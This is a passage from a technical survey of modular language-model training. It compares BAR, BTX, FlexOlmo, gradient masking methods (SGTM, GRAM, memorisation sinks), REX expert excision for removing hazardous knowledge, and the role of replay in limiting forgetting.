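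BTX is the fairest comparison for size because it also has five experts. BAR's 2.4-point lead comes entirely from code. The two have nearly the same average over the other six categories (49.0 for BAR and 49.1 for BTX). The researchers think that independently trained models perform better in their own domains but combine less well, which fits BTX's stronger result on mathematics. They trained only the router after joining the BTX experts, whereas the original method trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens, so their results may understate what BTX can do.

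Retraining the dense model with mid-training gave the best overall score. However, it requires the checkpoint from before mid-training and all the data for every domain, and developers have to repeat it whenever they change one domain. BAR is therefore cheaper and more convenient than full retraining, though its overall score is lower.

### Upgrading one expert

BAR lets developers replace one expert without retraining the others. The researchers replaced the code expert with one trained using newer data and reinforcement learning, then retrained the router. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points, and the largest change elsewhere was a 1.1-point gain in safety.

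These are good results for modularity because the design does not guarantee them. Adding the code expert changes the router and averages the expert's attention, embeddings and output head into the shared layers, and any of these changes could have hurt performance in the other domains. Because of the averaging, deleting the code expert would leave some of what the model learned from code in the shared layers, whereas deleting it in FlexOlmo would remove all of it.

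The exact gain is uncertain because the paper's results by benchmark include a second set of scores for the final model, in which code averages 48.3 instead of 49.9. With the lower average, the gain from the new code expert would be 14.8 points. The two sets differ by 4.8 points on one of the two programming tests, so a difference of a point or two between BAR and another method is weak evidence that either is better.

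### When the shared layers stay frozen

Freezing every shared layer, as FlexOlmo does, contains an update, but it prevented the model from learning in post-training. With the embeddings and output head frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on function calling, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. With both trainable, it scored 46.4. Function calls use special tokens that the model has not seen before, and it cannot adjust how it scores them when the output head is frozen.

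Reinforcement learning on mathematics also failed when the shared layers were frozen. Ai2's announcement of *Train Separately, Merge Together* describes the reward curve as "completely flat". The researchers think that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which the feed-forward blocks can store, while post-training changes behaviour, which also requires changes to attention. This is plausible, but they did not unfreeze attention, the embeddings and the output head one at a time, so the experiment does not show which of them reinforcement learning needs.

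In the same tests, freezing the embeddings and output head did little to protect old abilities. The average score on general tasks was 42.3 before tool-use training, and it fell to 38.9 with those parts frozen and to 39.3 with them trainable. Training the attention layers later, during reinforcement learning, did no visible harm to chat either. The mathematics expert's chat score rose from 40.9 to 42.5, and the code expert's from 40.1 to 41.0. Most of the loss in these runs therefore came from something other than training these parts of the model.

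### Lost chat ability with a frozen anchor

The anchor contains the original chat model's feed-forward weights and never changes, so one might expect it to preserve chat. It does not do so by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the mathematics expert on mathematics data alone, chat fell from 48.9 to 15.7. The other experts showed the same pattern:

| New expert | Chat, domain data only | Chat, general data added | Own domain, domain data only | Own domain, general data added |
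|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.7 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 41.9 |
| Code | 26.4 | 40.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Tool use | 21.9 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Safety | 19.8 | 38.1 | 96.9 | 94.6 |

The added general data was the instruction data used to train the original chat model, so this is a form of replay. With this data, the mathematics expert regained about three quarters of its lost chat score, and the other experts each regained about three fifths. The code and safety experts got slightly worse in their own domains, while the other two improved in theirs.

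A frozen copy of the old feed-forward weights did not protect refusals either. Training on mathematics data alone lowered the score on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 52.8 to 32.2. Adding general data raised the score to 66.6.

The way the layer combines its experts explains how this can happen. Suppose that the anchor $E_a$ and the domain expert $E_d$ both run on a token and that their weights add up to one. The output is then

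$$y = g_a E_a(x) + g_d E_d(x) = E_a(x) + g_d\big(E_d(x) - E_a(x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is what the original model would have produced from the same input. The second is the disturbance, which disappears only if the router gives the domain expert no weight on chat or if the domain expert gives the same output as the anchor. Training on mathematics alone encourages neither, because the loss contains no chat examples. If $g_d$ is 0.5, the output lies halfway between the anchor's output and that of an expert that has never trained on chat. General data adds examples on which a large disturbance raises the loss.

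Calling all of this loss forgetting may therefore be misleading, because the anchor still has the old weights but the new expert dilutes its output. An adapter causes damage in much the same way.

Researchers could measure the dilution by setting the anchor's weight to one on chat prompts. Any remaining loss would have to come from the changed shared layers. Ai2's *BAR* page lists the models needed for this test for download, including the original chat model, the standalone experts and the final model.

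### Losses in the joined model

General data restored only part of the model's chat ability, and joining the experts did not restore the rest. The final model scored 38.7 on chat, 10.2 points below the original and almost exactly the same as with continual post-training. Its score fell from 77.8 to 66.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 20.0 to 11.4 on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares open-ended answers. The two retrained dense models scored higher on chat, at 43.2 and 43.9.

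The researchers report that BAR updates one domain with "no degradation to existing domains". To support this, they added the four experts one at a time. The mathematics average fell only slightly, from 57.9 with only the mathematics expert to 56.2 with all four, but it combines two benchmarks that moved in opposite directions. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by about a fifth, from 40.0 to 31.6, while the score on the easier GSM8K rose from 75.8 to 80.8. Chat fell from 43.4 to 38.7 over the same additions, and almost all of that drop came when they added the code expert.

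Safety held up better, but the evidence that modularity was the reason is weak. In a conventional pipeline, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes after safety training and can weaken it. BAR trains safety separately, and the researchers credit this for its safety score of 94.0. But continual post-training scored 93.1, so BAR had little loss to prevent. Retraining with only post-training scored 92.8, and the version with mid-training scored 90.4.

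The safety average also includes a test of whether models unnecessarily refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks. BAR scored 88.0 on this test, compared with 100.0 for the original model and 98.8 for the model retrained without mid-training. On the four tests of harmful requests, BAR averaged 95.5 and the retrained model 91.4. BAR therefore refused more harmful requests than the retrained model but also more harmless ones, and much of this difference is lost when all five tests are averaged.

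### Running fewer experts

In principle, a mathematics question should need only the anchor and the mathematics expert, since the two trained as a pair. The researchers tested this by limiting how many experts the joined model could run per token, and they trained a new router for each limit:

| Experts active per token | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
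| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

With two experts active, the model scored 23.4 on mathematics, about the same as the original chat model. The anchor and the mathematics expert had reached 55.8 as a pair, so the router must often have selected other experts. The skill was not lost, because it returned when four or five experts were active. Safety depended much less on the number of active experts, and its score stayed at 86.5 even with one.

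This result limits what BAR can show about sparse routing. At full performance, BAR uses every expert, and the router only decides how much weight each receives. The separation between domains comes from the separate training runs, not from the routing of the finished model. FlexOlmo did better with sparse routing, since its performance on MMLU levelled off once four of its eight experts were active.

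Sometimes the choice of experts hardly matters. In *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models*, Lee, Wynter and Ganti (2024) joined four fine-tuned models of the same design. A router with random, untrained weights that picked two experts per token worked almost as well as running all four. These experts may have been similar enough to replace one another, while BAR's experts for mathematics and code had diverged during mid-training. In the same paper, two experts took 27 gigabytes of memory and six took 70, while eight did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor.

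Smaller experts could reduce this overhead. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank adapters attached to the public expert. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version did better than a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Low ranks were enough for knowledge tasks, but reasoning tasks needed higher ones. Most of BAR's gains came from mathematics and code, so its experts might be harder to shrink.

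## Training modules to specialise so that they can be changed or removed

The experts in BAR and FlexOlmo specialised because developers trained each one on different data. Developers train all the experts in an ordinary MoE model together on mixed data, and the loss does not require them to specialise by subject. Some training methods therefore make parts of the model specialise, so that a developer can later change or remove one with little harm to the rest.

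### Specialisation on tasks with known rules

In real text, nobody knows the ideal division of labour between modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore used artificial tasks made of 2 to 32 known rules. In the simplest version, each example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names the rule. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

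If one rule has coefficients 1 and 2 and another has 3 and −1, the inputs 2 and 1 should give 4 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Mittal and colleagues compared four types of model:

- A monolithic model is a single network that receives the inputs and the rule label.
- A modular model has one module per rule. Each module computes an output and a score for how much that output should count, using both the inputs and the label.
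- A "modular-op" model computes the weights of the modules from the label alone, so the inputs cannot distract it.
- A "GT-modular" model (for ground truth) has fixed assignments, with one module for each rule.

The modular and modular-op models have to learn which module should handle which rule. One way to fail is collapse, in which some modules go unused while others handle several rules. With $R$ equally common rules and $R$ modules, the researchers measured the worst case as

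$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work. The result is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module does none. A second measure averages the under-use over all modules.

Low collapse does not guarantee specialisation, so they also measured how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}.$$

Here $I(m; r)$ is the mutual information between module and rule, and lower values of $S$ mean better specialisation. Suppose there are four rules and four modules, where two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth handles none. Then $C_W$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.25. If every module did a quarter of the work on every rule, $C_W$ would be 0, but $S$ would be 1, the worst possible value. A router can therefore balance its load perfectly without any expert specialising.

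Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. Those with fixed assignments usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Models that had to learn the assignments generally beat the single network, but often only by a small margin. They collapsed more than a model that assigned work at random, and both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Computing the weights from the label alone helped only slightly. The modules could therefore have divided the work perfectly, but ordinary training did not lead them to do so.

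These models had no load-balancing loss, and the researchers suggest adding one as a possible remedy. They did not test forgetting. The study shows that a modular structure does not reliably produce specialisation, which is one of the conditions for containing an update.

### Masking gradients by label

A developer who knows which data belongs together can use that information during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking gradients according to the label of each training example. If a layer produces activations $a$ and the developer supplies a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

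$$x = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks the gradient, as in sparse memory fine-tuning. The output equals $a$ whatever the mask, but gradients flow back only through the entries where $m$ is 1. For text about biology, for example, the mask might be 1 for a few neurons reserved for biology and 0 for the others.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the gradients for the word "California" through a single entry of the vector passed between layers. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed. They use the term "absorption" for this effect, in which similar data tends to train the same part of a model once that part begins to specialise, even without a label.

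Absorption gives masking an advantage over data filtering, which deletes the labelled examples but still lets the model learn from any unwanted text that the labels miss. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Cloud and colleagues labelled only part of the data, and their method removed the chosen topic better than filtering did.

Masking activations is an imprecise way to protect weights, however. In a simple feed-forward block with $a = \phi(W_{\text{up}}x)$ and $y = W_{\text{down}}a$, the gradient for the down matrix is

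$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{\text{down}}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,a^\top.$$

The gradient of $W_{\text{down}}$ depends on the value of the activation $a$ but not on any gradient that flows back through $a$, so masking the gradient at $a$ does not stop $W_{\text{down}}$ from changing. The mask also removes part of the gradient that reaches earlier layers.

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), which instead computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It reserves some weights for the target subject and treats training text in one of three ways:

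| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Normal | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as general | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normal | All weights |

The rule for general text trains the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

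In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, and they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. At any given level of general performance, the resulting model knew less biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and even less than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Matching the general performance of ordinary training took about 5% to 6% more computation.

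The removal was also as hard to reverse as strict filtering, since both models needed 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology. In the same test, a model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) relearned it in only 50 steps. RMU is an unlearning method that trains a finished model so that unwanted text produces internal vectors pointing in a random direction.

The researchers measured absorption in small models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. When 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model left after removal was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

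### When separate parts depend on each other

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found two problems with using gradient masking to separate memorised passages from general language ability. They mixed 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, with 20,000 others. The repeated stories could update only "memorisation" neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and the others only "generalisation" neurons.

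The model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did, even with all its neurons active. Repeated stories also teach general language skills, and masking prevented the generalisation neurons from learning those skills. Removing the memorisation neurons made predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew as training continued.

Updating the memorisation and generalisation neurons separately did not make them independent, because both still contributed to the same output. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the memorisation neurons contribute 3. The generalisation neurons then learn to supply the other 7, so removing the memorisation neurons leaves an error of 3. Jacobs and colleagues had identified the same dependence between blended experts in 1991. SGTM should reduce this dependence by setting the reserved weights to zero on text labelled as general, so that the other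 weights have to produce the full 10. Ghosal and colleagues masked gradients without this step, so their result is evidence against masking gradients alone, but not necessarily against SGTM.

Their own solution trains a large set of shared neurons on every passage. Each passage also switches on its own selection from a pool of extra neurons, and that selection stays off for most other passages. The shared neurons tend to forget the details of one passage while learning from others. The extra neurons are exposed to less of this interference, so memorised details build up in them. The shared neurons also learn to work without any particular selection of extra neurons.

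Ghosal and colleagues tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Deleting the extra neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, so the separation was useful but far from complete. Performance on new text was about as good as with ordinary training, and better than when the stories appeared only once. The method also required the same neurons to be switched on each time a passage appeared. In smaller models, it still worked with errors in up to 10% of these assignments, but much less well at 50%.

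### Modules that a label switches on

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied label-based training to separate modules. Their method, GRAM, keeps a large core network in each feed-forward block and adds a small module for each sensitive subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

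The label of the training text determines which modules run. The model has no learned router that could drift, but its operator must decide which modules each user may use.

Text about a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module. In the main experiment, half of the batches of such text also updated the core and the shared layers, because blocking these updates completely would have made the model less competent in the subject. In 20% of general batches, a randomly chosen module ran alongside the core so that the core would learn to work with or without it.

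The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They expressed each loss as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

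With modules switched on or off, GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. GRAM needed one training run for the five combinations tested, while filtering would have required five. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of a removed subject restored little more ability than it did in the filtered models.

LoRA adapters worked about as well in this test. The researchers first trained a base model on data that excluded the sensitive subjects, froze it, and then trained one adapter per subject. When all the data has correct labels, keeping a subject out of the shared weights may therefore be enough, without gradient masking.

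GRAM did better than adapters in two harder tests. When half of the training data had no labels, the compute ratio on subjects that should have been absent was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and adapters. GRAM's modules also worked well when several ran together, while combining adapters generally worsened their performance. GRAM had never trained with all its modules active, and Roland and colleagues do not know why they work well together.

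They repeated the main comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both removal and filtering became more effective with size, although they trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. They did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which they say could strengthen or weaken it.

### Collateral damage in more and less separated models

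The experiments so far compare whole methods, which often differ in architecture as well as training. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the architecture and data the same and varied the share of training steps that used SGTM from 0% to 100%, with those steps at the end of training. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, again reserving some weights for biology. The more steps used SGTM, the less similar the models' internal vectors for biology were to those for other subjects.

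Instead of deleting the reserved weights, the researchers applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each complete model. They then compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while training on other text. It did about four times less damage in the most separated models than in the model trained without SGTM.
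- RMU also did about four times less damage, but the damage was already very small in every model.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values. It did about 1.3 times less damage, and the error ranges overlapped.

Models with SGTM in at least 60% of steps formed one group and those with 40% or less formed another, so the benefit did not grow steadily. But with RMU, the model with SGTM in 20% of steps did about as well as the group with at least 60%.

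Because the architecture was the same throughout, the training method must have caused the differences between models, but it is less certain that it did so by reducing overlap. SGTM also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which could make biology easier to unlearn even if the overlap stayed the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. They also measured the side effects of deliberate unlearning, and did not test whether the more separated models would lose less during ordinary fine-tuning on a new task.

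### Moving knowledge into new experts

SGTM and GRAM must be used while a model first learns the material, so they are unsuitable for finished models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge that a finished MoE model had learned. Their method, REX, adds experts for hazardous knowledge and later removes those experts. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with biology and cybersecurity as the hazardous subjects.

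REX begins by counting how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, it picks the eight experts with the largest difference,

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}},$$

and copies them. Subtracting general use avoids experts that are busy on every kind of text. The copies become the new target experts, and REX weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.

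REX then trains the model with the shared layers frozen. Both kinds of text update the router, but hazardous text updates only the target experts, and general text updates only the original ones. On general text, REX also sets the target experts' scores to minus infinity so that the router cannot select them and the original experts learn to work without them.

Two additional losses teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The mass loss concerns $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the target experts. It penalises a share below a set minimum on hazardous text and above a set maximum on general text. For Qwen3.5, the minimum was 0.75 and the maximum 0.02, and the loss was

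$$6\,[0.75 - \bar z]_+ \ \text{ for hazardous text}, \qquad [\bar z - 0.02]_+ \ \text{ for general text}.$$

Here $[u]_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the target experts received 60% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the loss would be $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$.

A low average share does not prevent the router from selecting a target expert and giving it a small weight. The rank loss therefore pushes the target experts out of the selection on general text:

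$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)\big].$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score with which an original expert would be selected, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any target expert, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If $s_K$ is 1.00 and $h_{\max}$ is 0.95, the target expert is not selected, but the loss is still 0.05 because the gap is smaller than the margin. This training matters because the finished model no longer has the mask that blocks the target experts on general text.

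After this stage, the target experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text, up from 17% to 27%. On cybersecurity text, for which there was much less training data, their share rose only to between 35% and 47%.

Jin and colleagues then remove the target experts, a step they call excision, and use a light version of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge in the remaining experts. To prepare a model for release, they put the target experts back, fine-tune the full model, and remove them again. Any hazardous knowledge gained during fine-tuning is meant to collect in the target experts and be removed with them.

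### Results after ordinary fine-tuning

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of general instruction data, excluding the life-science portions. On Qwen3.5, the REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. Of the nine competing methods, RMU had removed the most knowledge without ruining the model's general abilities, but the RMU model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

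The next table shows the steps separately for biology. Its RMU-only rows use the same settings as the cleanup in REX, so their scores differ from those of the separately tuned RMU baseline. They differ most on Gemma 4, where the tuned baseline scored 29.2% before fine-tuning and 60.8% afterwards.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
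| REX with excision but no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| REX with excision and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Excision and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Excision and cleanup, fine-tuning with the target experts restored, then excision | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The final row applies only when the developer does the fine-tuning, because an outsider who downloads the released model does not have the target experts. The row above it is a better guide to the effect of an outsider's fine-tuning, which would raise the score on Qwen3.5 to about 63%. This is still well below RMU's 78.8%, but the rise is about three times as large as in the main comparison.

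In the same row, fine-tuning Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 without the target experts brought the score back almost exactly to its level after excision alone, so it undid the cleanup but not the excision. On Gemma 4, some of the cleanup remained.

On cybersecurity, REX also had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all three models, but by a smaller margin. On Gemma 4 it scored 34.0%, compared with 35.5% for the best competing method. The experiments do not include deliberate fine-tuning on hazardous text, which would be a harder test.

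### Which parts of REX do the work

Excision alone left much of the hazardous knowledge in place. The models kept 65% to 84% of their original biology score, counting only the part above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to knowledge in parameters that the relocation stage never updates, such as attention and the always-active experts. Their experiments do not show how much each contributes.

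They argue that the target experts store the hazardous knowledge, because restoring those experts after the cleanup raised the Qwen3.5 score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But removing them before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. Much of the 48.4-point recovery may therefore come from knowledge elsewhere in the model. The cleanup changed experts in only three layers, and restoring the target experts lets hazardous text largely bypass the routed experts.

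An ablation on Intern-S2 removed some of the training rules. The scores are for biology before the cleanup. Each score in the full-model column is the score after excision plus the reported drop.

| Rules used | Full model | After excision | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| No blocking of target experts on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
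| Gradient masking only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The complete method left the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge after excision, but excision removed about the same amount in every version, and slightly more with gradient masking alone. The other rules lowered the final score mainly because the full model already had less of this knowledge before excision. They seem to have made the model lose hazardous knowledge instead of moving more of it into the target experts.

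No version in this ablation used the added experts without gradient masking, so the effect of expansion alone is unknown. This gap matters more because in four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the target experts had a learning rate of zero during relocation. They therefore remained copies of existing experts, and the hazardous text could train only the router. In those cases, the separation must have come from copying and weakening the original experts, training them on general text, and changing the routing. A useful control would copy and weaken the experts as before, then remove the copies without any training.

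Another control shows that it matters which experts are removed. On Intern-S2, removing eight random original experts per layer left the biology score at 78.9% on average, compared with 64.3% after removing the target experts. Removing the experts that REX had copied would be a closer comparison.

The removal also harmed related knowledge. On Qwen3.5, accuracy on ten biology and health subjects in the MMLU test fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning raised it back to 69.9%.

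## How much structure adds beside replay and on-policy training

REX and the selection rules only work on a model with separate experts. Replay also works on dense models, and so does on-policy training, in which a model learns from text it produced itself. A developer who can use one of these methods may gain little from a modular design. To test this, researchers have to train dense and MoE models on the same data and measure both learning and forgetting.

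### Dense and MoE models with similar pretraining losses

*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* reports an experiment of this kind with three models, chosen because they had reached similar losses in pretraining. The first is a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters. The second is an MoE model that stores 2.4 billion parameters and uses about 500 million per token. The third, NESTOR, is a new design that is about the same size as the MoE model but also routes tokens among separate attention blocks.

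They trained each model on about 500 million tokens from one new domain (books, mathematics, code or German), restarting from the same checkpoint for each domain. They then repeated the runs with old web text making up a quarter of the tokens. In the table, gain is the fall in loss on the new domain and forgetting is the rise in loss on web text, both averaged over the four domains.

| Training data | Model | Gain | Forgetting | Final loss on web text |
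|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain only | Dense | 0.735 | 0.316 | 3.096 |
| New domain only | MoE | 0.734 | 0.261 | 3.072 |
| New domain only | NESTOR | 0.732 | 0.254 | 3.033 |
| 25% replay | Dense | 0.696 | 0.087 | 2.866 |
| 25% replay | MoE | 0.687 | 0.076 | 2.886 |
| 25% replay | NESTOR | 0.687 | 0.073 | 2.851 |

Without replay, the dense model forgot 21% more than the MoE model. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token in web text fell by 27% in the dense model and 23% in the MoE model. Replay cut forgetting by about 70% in all three models but reduced the gain by about 6%. With replay, the dense model forgot 13% more than the MoE model, and the mean probability fell by about 8% in the dense model and about 7% in the MoE model.

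Replay had a much larger effect on forgetting than the architecture did. A dense model with replay forgot a third as much as an MoE model without it. Thérien and colleagues' study of router robustness supports the same conclusion.

The models learned almost the same amount on average, so learning less does not explain why the MoE model forgot less. On code, the dense model learned slightly less than the MoE model (a gain of 0.688 versus 0.712) and forgot 30% more. On books, it forgot only 10% more. The researchers ran each setting once, but the dense model forgot more in all four domains, both with and without replay, so the direction of the difference is probably not due to chance.

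A model that forgets less can still end up worse. With replay, the dense model forgot more than the MoE model but still finished with a lower loss on web text, because it had started with a lower one (2.779, compared with 2.810).

### What the match leaves uncontrolled

Matching the models on pretraining loss left other differences. The MoE model stores more than twice as many parameters as the dense model, and the dense model was pretrained on twice as much text, 50 billion tokens instead of 25 billion. A dense model with 2.4 billion parameters might have forgotten less than the smaller dense model. Separate experts may therefore account for only part of the 21% difference.

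The routing statistics give another reason to doubt that the experts kept the domains apart. In the MoE model, one choice of expert revealed on average only 0.25 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify which of five kinds of text a token came from, so most experts processed a mixture of domains. The model was also an imperfect example of an MoE, because its first-layer router sent about 70% of web-text tokens to each of two experts and never selected one of the others.

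The researchers froze the routers of both sparse models, as Li, Lin and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. In the MoE model, training still changed the set of experts for 21.7% of the new domain's tokens, because it changed the vectors entering the routers. Training the routers as well raised this to 30.7%, so about 70% of the change in routing occurred even with frozen routers. Further training on web text alone changed 11% of the assignments, so some change is normal. These measurements cover routing on new text and do not show how much freezing the routers reduced forgetting.

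All of these models are small, and none had learned to hold conversations or refuse requests. The experiment measured loss on text, so it provides no evidence about weakened refusals or broad misbehaviour.

### Why separate attention added little

NESTOR tests whether shared attention is a major source of forgetting. Each of its layers has eight "columns" with their own attention matrices and experts. A router sends each token to as few as three columns in the early layers and to all eight in the last ones. NESTOR forgot less than the MoE model, by 3% without replay and 5% with it.

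The paper's theory led one to expect more. It considers a one-layer linear model that learns a new category of text, $Q$, after several old ones. In the MoE version, the prediction for an old category $c$ is

$$f_c = B_c A_c V m,$$

where $m$ summarises the relevant context, $A_c$ and $B_c$ belong to an expert for that category, and $V$ is an attention matrix that all categories share. Training on $Q$ gives the old expert no gradient, but it changes $V$. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, then after a short training time $t$ the old prediction has changed by approximately

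$$-t\,B_c\,(A_c A_Q^\top)\,\Xi\,m,$$

where $\Xi$ depends on the errors the model makes on $Q$. The product $A_c A_Q^\top$ measures the overlap between the directions that the two categories' experts read. If those directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and the old category is unaffected to this order. With separate columns there is no shared $V$, and the old categories do not change at all.

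In this theory, each token uses one column and the model knows the token's category. NESTOR meets neither condition. A single choice of column carried only 0.05 bits of information about the source of the text, even less than a choice of expert, so all the columns learned from every domain. The small benefit therefore shows that dividing attention into parts does little when the router does not send different domains to different parts, not that attention is harmless.

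In the linear model, freezing $V$ would prevent this forgetting just as well as separate columns would, without limiting what the model can represent. So in that model, a training rule can replace a structural change, but the tool-use and mathematics experiments in *Train Separately, Merge Together* suggest that freezing shared layers can hurt performance in a real model.

### What replay does to an update

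Replay works differently from separation because it puts the old data back into the loss. If a share $\alpha$ of each batch is old, training lowers

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

Let $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradients of the two losses. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes the old loss by approximately

$$-\eta\big[(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\big].$$

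Suppose $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is −0.2 and $\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$ is 1. Without replay, the step raises the old loss by $0.2\eta$. With 25% replay, it lowers the old loss by $0.1\eta$. Perfectly separate experts would make $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ zero, which would leave the old loss unchanged. Replay can also repair existing damage, and its effect grows as the model forgets because $g_{\text{old}}$ grows.

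Replay either adds computation or displaces new data. For a fixed amount of new text, 25% replay requires a third more training tokens and 50% replay requires twice as many. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested dense models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on up to five languages in turn with 100 billion tokens of each. It found that 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but raising replay to 50% was a worse one.

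They also combined replay with Reptile, which encourages the gradients of different batches to point in similar directions. After every 500 batches, Reptile moves the weights back so that only a tenth of the change remains. This step adds almost no computation, and combining it with replay also stabilised learning. They left out modular architectures, whose benefits they describe as "largely considered unrelated to replay", so their experiments can't test that assumption.

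Replay also needs suitable old data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not have the pretraining text, and ordinary web text contains few examples of refusals. The BAR researchers had the original chat model's instruction data, so they could replay suitable examples.

### Reinforcement learning and the distance from the original model

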